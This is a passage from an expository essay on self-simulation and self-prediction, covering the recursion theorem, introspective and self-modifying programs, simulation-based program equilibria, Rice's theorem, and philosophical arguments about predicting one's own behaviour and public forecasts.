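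Neukart and colleagues add that quantum physics prevents exact forecasts. Particles fired at a target under the same conditions can land in different places, and the theory gives only the probabilities. An exact description is also very long. To describe 300 quantum bits in full, an ordinary computer would need 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer could represent the bits directly, but they hold that even one with billions of good quantum bits could not simulate our universe.

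The argument about size is the strongest of these. A computer with 1,000 memory cells cannot hold the exact state of a universe with 10,000 cells, unless that state is very regular. Running slowly doesn't give the computer more room. The argument about increasing disorder is weaker, because in a universe that follows fixed laws without chance, the starting state and the elapsed time determine everything, however disordered the universe becomes. The computer still needs room to unpack this short description, so the problem is again size.

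The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Wolpert assumes unlimited memory and no randomness, while Neukart and colleagues start from known physics, in which memory is limited and some events are random. If they are right, Wolpert's assumptions don't hold in our universe, but his proof is still valid.

Wolpert disagrees more directly with an argument he cites from the physicist Sean Carroll. Carroll argues that every simulated universe has less computing power than the one simulating it, so there must be a lowest level whose inhabitants cannot simulate anything. Wolpert replies that his lemma refutes the premise, because a universe can simulate itself and is not weaker than itself. This is correct if power means what a computer can work out given unlimited time and memory. If each level gets only a share of a fixed number of steps, as in the earlier table, Carroll's argument holds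 and there is a lowest level.

### The introspection program

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, propose that an AI system must be able to simulate its own operation if it is to keep improving itself without human help. They model this ability on a step-limited self-simulating program in Nigel Cutland's textbook on computability, and credit the book with naming such a program "introspection".

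Let *f*<sub>T</sub>(*x*) be a program that simulates the program *x* for T steps. Rogers's form of the recursion theorem gives a program *e* that does the same as *f*<sub>T</sub>(*e*), so running *e* simulates *e* for T steps. Zhang and colleagues describe this program as related to von Neumann's machine, with a simulator in place of the constructor.

They state that the limit T is important because otherwise *f*<sub>T</sub> would not be total and the theorem would not apply. This is a mistake. The program needs the limit in order to finish, but the theorem applies without it. Rogers's form does require a total function, but the function here turns one text into another, and writing the text of a program that simulates *x* always succeeds, even if that program would run forever. Kleene's form does not need a total function. Without the limit, the theorem supplies a program that does the same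 as a simulation of itself. As Jones's example showed, this is true of every program, and the one that the proof constructs never halts.

The limit also restricts what the program can compute about itself. Simulating T steps takes *e* more than T steps, so the simulation always stops before the end of *e*'s run and never produces its result. It may not even reach the program's main work. In Jones's experiments with the language 1#, programs built using Moss's version of the proof first spent between 20,000 and 40,000 steps constructing their own text. With T set to 10,000, such a program would simulate only part of that construction.

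Zhang and colleagues extend the construction to self-improvement. They add a part that scores the simulated run and a part that changes the program's text to raise the score. Let *f*(*x*) be the changed text of *x*. They apply the theorem to get a program *ω* that does the same as *f*(*ω*), and conclude that *ω* examines and modifies itself.

Taken literally, their equation means that *ω* behaves exactly like its modified version *f*(*ω*), so the modification makes no difference. Rogers's form guarantees that such a program exists for any total computable *f*. Kleene's form gives them the program they want, one that outputs a modified version of itself. If *p* on (*y*, *x*) outputs the text *f*(*y*), then the theorem supplies a program *e* that outputs *f*(*e*). We can then run *f*(*e*), which may output a further version.

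Such a program exists, but nothing guarantees that each version is better than the last. Zhang and colleagues only conjecture that a system can sustain this kind of self-modification if and only if it is complex enough to support introspection. They state the "only if" half for their formal model and add that actual performance gains depend on how the system scores and changes itself.

They then consider large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. They review experiments and conclude that these models show only "quasi-introspection", such as some ability to monitor their own reasoning. They find no evidence that a model has complete access to a description of itself. For a model on its own, such a description would have to cover its weights and the mechanism that runs them adequately, though not necessarily by copying every weight. They suggest several possible obstacles,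 including the limited depth of computation for each piece of output.

Zhang and colleagues rightly call this an assessment of today's designs rather than a consequence of Kleene's theorem. The theorem shows that a program can have full access to its own text, but not whether any given system does. They also conclude only that evidence for the ability is lacking, which is weaker than evidence that the ability is absent.

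### Stopping by chance

A self-simulation can also end without a step limit or a shrinking input. In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld showed how to do this for programs that play games against each other.

In these games, each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before choosing a move. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players each decide whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A natural strategy is to run the opponent's program and copy its move. But if both players submit this program, each run of one program starts a run of the other, and neither ever makes a move.

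Oesterheld's program cooperates immediately with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates the opponent and copies its move. When two such programs meet, each level of the chain has a 95% chance of starting another simulation. The chain therefore ends eventually, after 19 simulations on average, and has about a 0.6% chance of exceeding 100. The last program in the chain cooperates, and each program above it copies the move of the one it simulated, so both players always cooperate.

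The program loses little by occasionally cooperating without simulating its opponent. An opponent that always defects gets 5 points in 5% of games and 1 point in the rest, an average of 1.2, while a copy of Oesterheld's program would get 3. Cooperation is therefore stable, and the two programs' texts do not need to be identical. A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would defect against an opponent whose code differed only by one extra comment.

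The slowdown from piled-up interpreters matters here too. Each level is 95% as likely to run as the one above. If it also took ten times as many steps, it would add 9.5 times as much to the average running time, so the average would be infinite, even though every game would end with probability 1. The method works well only if a program can run simulations at about normal speed, as it can with `exec`.

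With three players, there is another problem. Each program that does not stop has to simulate two others, so the runs form a branching tree. At a stopping probability of 5%, each run starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the tree usually grows faster than chance can prune it. If *h* is the probability that the whole tree ends, then

*h* = 0.05 + 0.95 × *h*<sup>2</sup>,

because a run either stops at once or needs both of its branches to end. The solution that applies is *h* = 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%, so nearly 95% of games would never finish.

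Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this limitation in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025). They generalised Oesterheld's program to games with any number of players, and in one version assumed that all the programs have access to the same random numbers, which lets every run at a given depth stop together. They proved that these programs can sustain essentially every outcome that programs able to read each other's texts can sustain. Without shared random numbers, their programs still sustain many more outcomes than Oesterheld's, but they proved that no programs that rely on simulation can sustain all the outcomes that text-reading programs can.

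## Predicting one's own behaviour

A program that runs a model of itself gets the result too late to be a prediction, so it needs a quicker method. One candidate is a forecaster, a program that works out from any program's text what that program will output. Kleene's theorem lets any program apply a forecaster to its own text, but it also shows that no forecaster can be right about every program.

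Let P be a program that takes any program text and always answers yes or no. Its task is to forecast the output of every program that outputs yes or no. About programs that do anything else, such as run for ever, P may answer as it likes. Now take the three-line program that rebuilds its own text, and change the last line and its copy in the stored string:

```
y = "e = 'y = %r\\n%s' % (y, y)\nprint(not P(e))"
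e = 'y = %r\n%s' % (y, y)
print(not P(e))
```

Here `P(e)` runs the forecaster on the text `e`, and `not` swaps yes and no. (A complete program would also contain P's instructions, both in the code and in the string.) The program outputs the opposite of P's answer. Since P always answers, the program always outputs yes or no. It is therefore one of the programs P has to predict correctly, but P's prediction is wrong.

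The argument does not depend on how P works, so a better forecaster would also fail. The University of Waterloo notes call the recursion theorem "diagonalization in a box" because it replaces the usual argument from the diagonal of an infinite table. The contrary program in the table argument is guaranteed to contradict the forecast only when its input is its own text, whereas Fenner's version, built with the recursion theorem, contradicts the forecast on every input.

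### Halting and Rice's theorem

The best-known question of this kind is whether a program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answers it correctly. By the recursion theorem, there is a program *e* that runs H on its own text, then runs for ever if H outputs "it stops" and stops if H outputs "it runs for ever". H is wrong about *e* either way, so no such H exists, which means that the halting problem is *undecidable*.

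Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this from stopping to what programs compute. It concerns properties that depend only on a program's answers, so that two programs that give the same answers either both have the property or both lack it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

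To prove this, let *e* on input *x* first run D on *e*'s own text. If D classifies *e* as having the property, *e* does whatever B does on *x*, so it lacks the property. Otherwise *e* does whatever A does on *x*, so it has the property. D is therefore wrong about *e*. Rogers's form of the recursion theorem gives a shorter proof. An editor that used D to replace every program that has the property with B, and every other program with A, would change the behaviour of every program, which Rogers's form rules out.

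The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, or about what it does within a fixed number of steps:

| Question about a program | Can one program answer it for all programs? |
|---|---|
| Is its text longer than 1,000 characters? | Yes, by counting |
| Does it stop within 1,000 steps on input 5? | Yes, by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it ever stop on input 5? | No |
| Does it output 7 on every input? | No |
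| Are its answers always larger for larger inputs? | No |

### Programs that forecast themselves correctly

These results exclude a *general* forecaster. A particular program can forecast itself perfectly well:

```
print('The next line will be 7')
print(7)
```

A program can also announce a result that its programmer did not know. It could multiply 17 by 23, print "the next line will be 391", and then print 391. The announcement comes before the output but after the multiplication, so the program saves no work by predicting itself.

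Case presents the halting proof as a game in which one player submits a candidate forecaster and the other replies with a program built to make its forecast wrong. The second player always wins, so every forecaster fails on some program. If the program came first, the player choosing the forecaster could always win, because the program's output is either yes or no, and one of two trivial forecasters ("always yes" and "always no") is right about it. So no single program defeats every forecaster.

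We can correct P by defining P′, which gives the right answer about the program that contradicted P's prediction and agrees with P about everything else. But another program does the opposite of what P′ predicts, and each further correction leaves a new exception.

A forecaster can avoid ever being wrong if it is allowed to give no answer. An interpreter, for example, forecasts a program's output by running the program. When the program is built to do the opposite of what the interpreter forecasts, the interpreter never returns a forecast, so it makes no false one.

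We can also turn the contrary program into a compliant one by deleting the word `not` from its code and its stored string. It then outputs whatever P forecasts, so P is right about it whichever answer P gives. This holds even if P contains no information about programs, because its forecast causes the outcome.

### A forecast with a deadline

A forecaster might avoid these difficulties by dealing only with programs that stop, and by having a fixed time in which to answer. Suppose that P has a million steps to forecast a program's output. We can write a program *e* that does the following:

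1. Rebuild *e*'s own text.
2. Run P on that text for a million steps, counting them.
3. If P has answered, output the opposite. If it has not, output no.

This program always stops, and any forecast that P delivers on time is false. If the interpreter takes ten steps for each step of P, *e* needs a little over ten million steps. A forecaster with 11 million steps that runs *e* at full speed can finish the run and report the result. But the program that waits 11 million steps for this forecaster needs more than 110 million. A later deadline therefore allows correct forecasts of more programs, but never of all of them.

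This limit applies even to languages in which every program halts. No program with bounded loops can predict the output of all such programs, because the predictor could be turned into another bounded-loop program that does the opposite of whatever is predicted for it. A Python program can predict them all by running them, because the program that would contradict its predictions needs unbounded loops.

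Knowing in advance that a program is well behaved does not always help either. Fenner considers a procedure S that must give an upper limit on how many inputs a program accepts, but only for programs that always stop and accept finitely many inputs. For other programs, S may give any answer or none. S fails on a program R that takes a number *x* and runs S on R's own text for *x* steps. If S has not finished by then, R rejects *x*. If S has finished after *t* steps with the limit *n*, R accepts *x* if it is at most *t* + *n* and otherwise rejects it.

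Suppose S finishes after 500 steps and gives the limit 20. R then accepts the 21 numbers from 500 to 520, one more than the limit. If S never finishes, R accepts nothing, so R is one of the programs for which S had to give an answer.

### Knowing the text and knowing the behaviour

A program's text and input together determine everything it will do, but having its own text does not guarantee that a program can work out every fact about its own behaviour. The contrary program has its complete text, and so does the forecaster it uses, yet the forecast is wrong.

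Rice's theorem explains why Case's low-level self-models do not always yield his higher-level ones, such as "I compute a strictly increasing function". A program can always obtain its own text by Kleene's method, but no general method can determine from a program's text whether such a statement about what it computes is true.

Even a short program can have its own text and be far from knowing what it will do. Take a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Its text is only a few lines long, and the program can easily contain a copy of it. But knowing whether the program stops means knowing the answer to a question that Christian Goldbach raised in 1742 and that mathematicians could not answer for centuries.

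A program can sometimes establish a higher-level fact about its own behaviour by finding a proof of it. Suppose that a program outputs 2*x* when its input is a number *x*. Running it on a million numbers would show only that the answers increase over those million, but a short proof covers all numbers, because 2(*x* + 1) is always larger than 2*x*. A programmer could therefore add a part that, on the input "why?", rebuilds the program's text and searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that the program's answers always increase. The search ends because such a proof exists.

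Another forecaster searches through all possible proofs for a proof that a given program outputs yes or a proof that it outputs no, and reports whichever it finds. If the axioms prove only true statements, its reports are always true. Its contrary program must then run for ever, because a proof that it outputs one answer would make it output the other.

Fenner uses a similar program, R, to prove Gödel's theorem. R searches for a proof that R itself runs for ever, and stops if it finds one. If R found a proof, it would stop, and the axioms would have proved something false. So if the axioms prove only truths, R runs for ever, but the axioms cannot prove that it does.

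Some higher-level self-knowledge comes from observing past behaviour rather than from low-level self-knowledge. A person who knows they are grumpy on 85% of mornings learned this from past mornings, without a diagram of their brain. A program could also keep a record of its past answers and extrapolate. This gives evidence about the next answer but no guarantee, and a program can contradict this kind of forecast as easily as any other.

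### Popper's predictor inside the world

Philosophers came to self-prediction through determinism, the view that the present state of the world and the laws of nature fix everything that will happen. Pierre-Simon Laplace had imagined an intelligence that knew both and could calculate the whole future. In 1950, Karl Popper asked whether a predictor that is itself part of the physical world could do the same.

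*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) summarises Popper's three arguments that a predictor cannot fully predict its own future. Two of them are close to the regress argument. In one, a physical predictor cannot describe its own act of describing, and in the other, it cannot contain enough information about itself. In the third, which relies on Gödel's theorem, a computer cannot predict whether it will later be able to answer a question about the consistency of the information it will then have.

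Rummens and Cuypers find none of this fully convincing, and think Popper himself seems to have admitted as much. They answer the Gödel argument by imagining a predictor that responds to every mathematical question with an error message. The message is a physical event like any other, and the predictor can easily foresee it.

Popper's two arguments about description concern missing information. They are strong against a predictor that needs an up-to-date record of its entire configuration, but weaker against one that needs only its starting configuration, which a program can reconstruct. The second kind of predictor still lacks the time to finish the calculation before the event.

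Popper later based an argument on the growth of knowledge. According to *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999), he held that nobody can completely predict this growth from within the world. If we could say today exactly what we will discover tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. The program that announces 391 is in the same position, because it has to do the multiplication before it can announce the result.

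### Scriven's contrary agent

The philosopher Michael Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, moved the difficulty from the predictor to the person being predicted. He began with forecasts that defeat themselves once people learn of them. A reckless driver who is refused insurance can infer the insurer's prediction, drive more carefully, and prove it wrong. Scriven called people *contrapredictive* if they care more about defying a prediction than about which option they end up with. If the options are worth 3, 5 and 10 to someone, defiance has to be worth more than 7, so that choosing the worst option in defiance is better than choosing the best one if it was predicted.

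Such a person could choose at random. A predictor would then be right once in ten times if there were ten options, which makes the person as unpredictable as dice or atoms. Scriven thought that people can sometimes do better, even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. Suppose that Carol is contrapredictive, knows all the information that Paul is using to predict her, and has time to work out what follows from it:

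1. Suppose Paul's information implies that Carol will choose tea.
2. Carol can draw the same conclusion, so she knows that Paul predicts tea.
3. She therefore chooses something else, and the prediction is false.

Scriven concluded that Paul's information either contains a mistake or implies no prediction. He held that this refutes determinism only if determinism means that everything is predictable in principle, since we can still explain Carol's choice afterwards by exact laws.

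He anticipated the reply that Carol is predictable because she always does the opposite of what Paul predicts. If she has ten options, this tells an onlooker only which one she will not take. If she is also contrary towards the onlookers and knows what they know, she can defy nine predictors at once, since nine predictions leave at least one option free.

He also suggested an experiment to show that people have the freedom his argument requires. Somebody guesses whether he will turn his head left or right and tells him the guess, and he does the opposite. Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have predicted. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so he has almost certainly defied at least one that did.

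The experiment shows that a person can defy an *announced* prediction, but a machine can easily do so too. Rummens and Cuypers call this disposition a mechanism and point out that a programmer can give it to a computer by having it output 1 whenever it receives 0, and 0 whenever it receives 1. So nothing in the argument is special to human beings, and a person need not be unpredictable to be free. In their example, a correct prediction that I will help my neighbour mend a shed tomorrow takes no freedom away from me if I see no good reason not to help.

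They also found a mistake in Scriven's conclusion. Suppose the predictor has to write down 0 or 1, writes 0 if it can find no consistent answer, and then shows the agent what it wrote. It will write 0 and the agent will choose 1. Anyone can work this out beforehand, including the predictor, so the information does imply a correct prediction, contrary to Scriven's claim. But the predictor cannot write down 1, because the agent would then choose 0.

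Here, nothing is missing. The predictor has all the information and all the time it needs, and only the contrary response stands in its way. Rummens and Cuypers put this as an equation. If the agent's action is some function *f* of the prediction P, a correct prediction has to satisfy

P = *f*(P).

For the contrary agent this becomes P = not-P, which has no solution. For an agent who always does what others predict, it becomes P = P, which every prediction satisfies, as with the compliant program.

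### Lewis and Richardson on calculating time

Scriven's case differs in that the prediction is secret, so Carol has to reproduce Paul's calculation before she can defy it. In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argued that this requires a hidden premise about time. They call Paul the predictor and Carol the avoider.

The predictor's failure is interesting only if he has enough time to finish his calculation. Otherwise it shows only that he was too slow. The avoider also has to finish hers to know which prediction to defy. But how much each has to calculate depends on how much the other does. Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that both can have enough time to finish, and they see no reason to accept it.

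The claim that "both can do enough calculation" is ambiguous, and they think this makes the premise easy to miss. For any avoider, some predictor has enough time to finish calculating, and for any predictor, some avoider does. Both statements are true, but neither implies that a predictor and an avoider could each have enough time against the other.

The premise is false if each party works by retracing the other's calculation. Each would then need all of the other's steps and some more, which is impossible with any finite number of steps. Similarly, no program finishes a full simulation of its own run.

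Lewis and Richardson's own reason for rejecting the premise was less independent, since it was that the premise leads to Scriven's conclusion. The program with a deadline supports them better. A forecaster with a million steps fails to predict *e*, which needs ten million. A forecaster with 11 million steps predicts *e* correctly, and *e* stops before it could have reproduced that forecast. Whichever has more time succeeds, and the two never both finish.

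Lewis and Richardson considered an avoider who can take as long as she likes, postponing her choice until she has reproduced the prediction or found out that the predictor cannot finish. She would be unpredictable, but if the predictor could also take as long as he liked, neither would ever stop, so she would have to be capable of endless calculation. They did not accept that this is possible even in principle. They granted that for any possible predictor there is some avoider whom he cannot predict, but denied that there is some avoider whom no possible predictor can predict. Case's game depends on the same distinction.

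Rummens and Cuypers reply that speed is irrelevant. They require the predictor to commit to a prediction at a definite time, well before the action, so an agent who learns of it has time to do the opposite, however fast the predictor calculates. This is right, but their agent reads the prediction, whereas Lewis and Richardson's objection concerns an agent who has to calculate it. A secret prediction can succeed if the predictor has more time than the agent, but a prediction that the agent sees fails because the agent does the opposite.

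Someone predicting her own choice cannot keep the prediction secret from herself. Scriven mentions this case, in which Carol and Paul are the same person, and credits the neuroscientist Donald MacKay with the most illuminating treatment of it. If she is contrary, she will act against any prediction she makes, and extra time will not help. But few people want to defy their own predictions. If someone decides to have tea, predicts that she will and then has it, she has predicted herself correctly.

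### Public forecasts that come true

Most real audiences react to a forecast to some extent, but neither wholly defy it nor wholly comply with it. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and the economist Herbert Simon, in a paper on election polls the same year, argued that a forecaster can often allow for this reaction. Simon had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, according to *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025).

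Suppose that a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a forecast. For every point above 50 in a published forecast, half a point of the vote stays at home, and for every point below 50, half a point more turns out. A forecast of 60% would then produce a result of 55%, so it would be wrong. If the forecast is F, the result is 60 − (F − 50)/2, and the forecast is right if

F = 60 − (F − 50)/2.

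The solution is 56.67%, to two decimal places. A pollster who publishes this figure will be right, although it would have been wrong if kept secret.

Simon showed with a drawing that such a figure exists in every case of this type. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) reproduces his argument. The drawing plots each possible forecast along the bottom and the result it would cause up the side, both from 0 to 100. The line runs from the left edge to the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must touch the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the result equals the forecast. This is the one-dimensional form of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, which also accounts for Peirce's point that maps itself.

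The argument fails if the reaction jumps. Scriven objected that elections may well produce a jump at 50%, because that is where a forecast changes the expected winner. Suppose a candidate has 54% support, and 7% of voters desert if a forecast shows the candidate winning. Every forecast of 50% or more then produces 47%, and every forecast below 50% produces 54%, so no published forecast can be right. If only 3% deserted, a forecast of 51% would be correct.

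The contrary program is the extreme case, since a yes-or-no forecast has no values between yes and no. If the forecast may be a percentage, a contrary agent can still be predictable. Scriven suggested that an agent who is told she will pick from a certain half of the options *r*% of the time could do so (100 − *r*)% of the time. But a forecast of 50% would still be correct, because 100 − 50 is 50. To defy that forecast too, she must add an exception at 50, which creates a jump in how her behaviour depends on the forecast.

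Even if a correct public forecast exists, the forecaster can find it only by knowing how people will respond to every possible forecast, including how far they will believe it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, remarks that forecasters may therefore never discover the correct figure. Simon's method also assumes that the forecaster knows more than the voters do. Scriven observed that a single rich voter who wanted to defy the forecast could repeat the poll, work out the published figure's intended effect and upset the exact percentage. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a general model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

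Palacio-Vera distinguishes two kinds of audience. *Hermits* do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam there. *Trackers* do what they expect others to do, like depositors who withdraw their money because they expect a run on the bank. If everyone is a tracker and everyone believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no private forecast could be. The forecaster then needs credibility, and knowledge of the economy matters little.

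A forecaster may also have a reason to avoid the self-consistent figure. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) shows that forecasters who are paid for accuracy generally do best with some other forecast. Suppose that the chance of a bank run is 10% plus eight-tenths of the published forecast. A forecast of 50% produces a chance of 50%, and no other forecast matches the chance it produces. If the penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and what happens, counting a run as 1 and no run as 0, the average penalty for this forecast is 0.25. A forecast of 100% raises the chance to 90% and lowers the average penalty to 0.10. The forecaster scores better with this forecast, even though it is wrong by ten points, because it makes the outcome much less uncertain.
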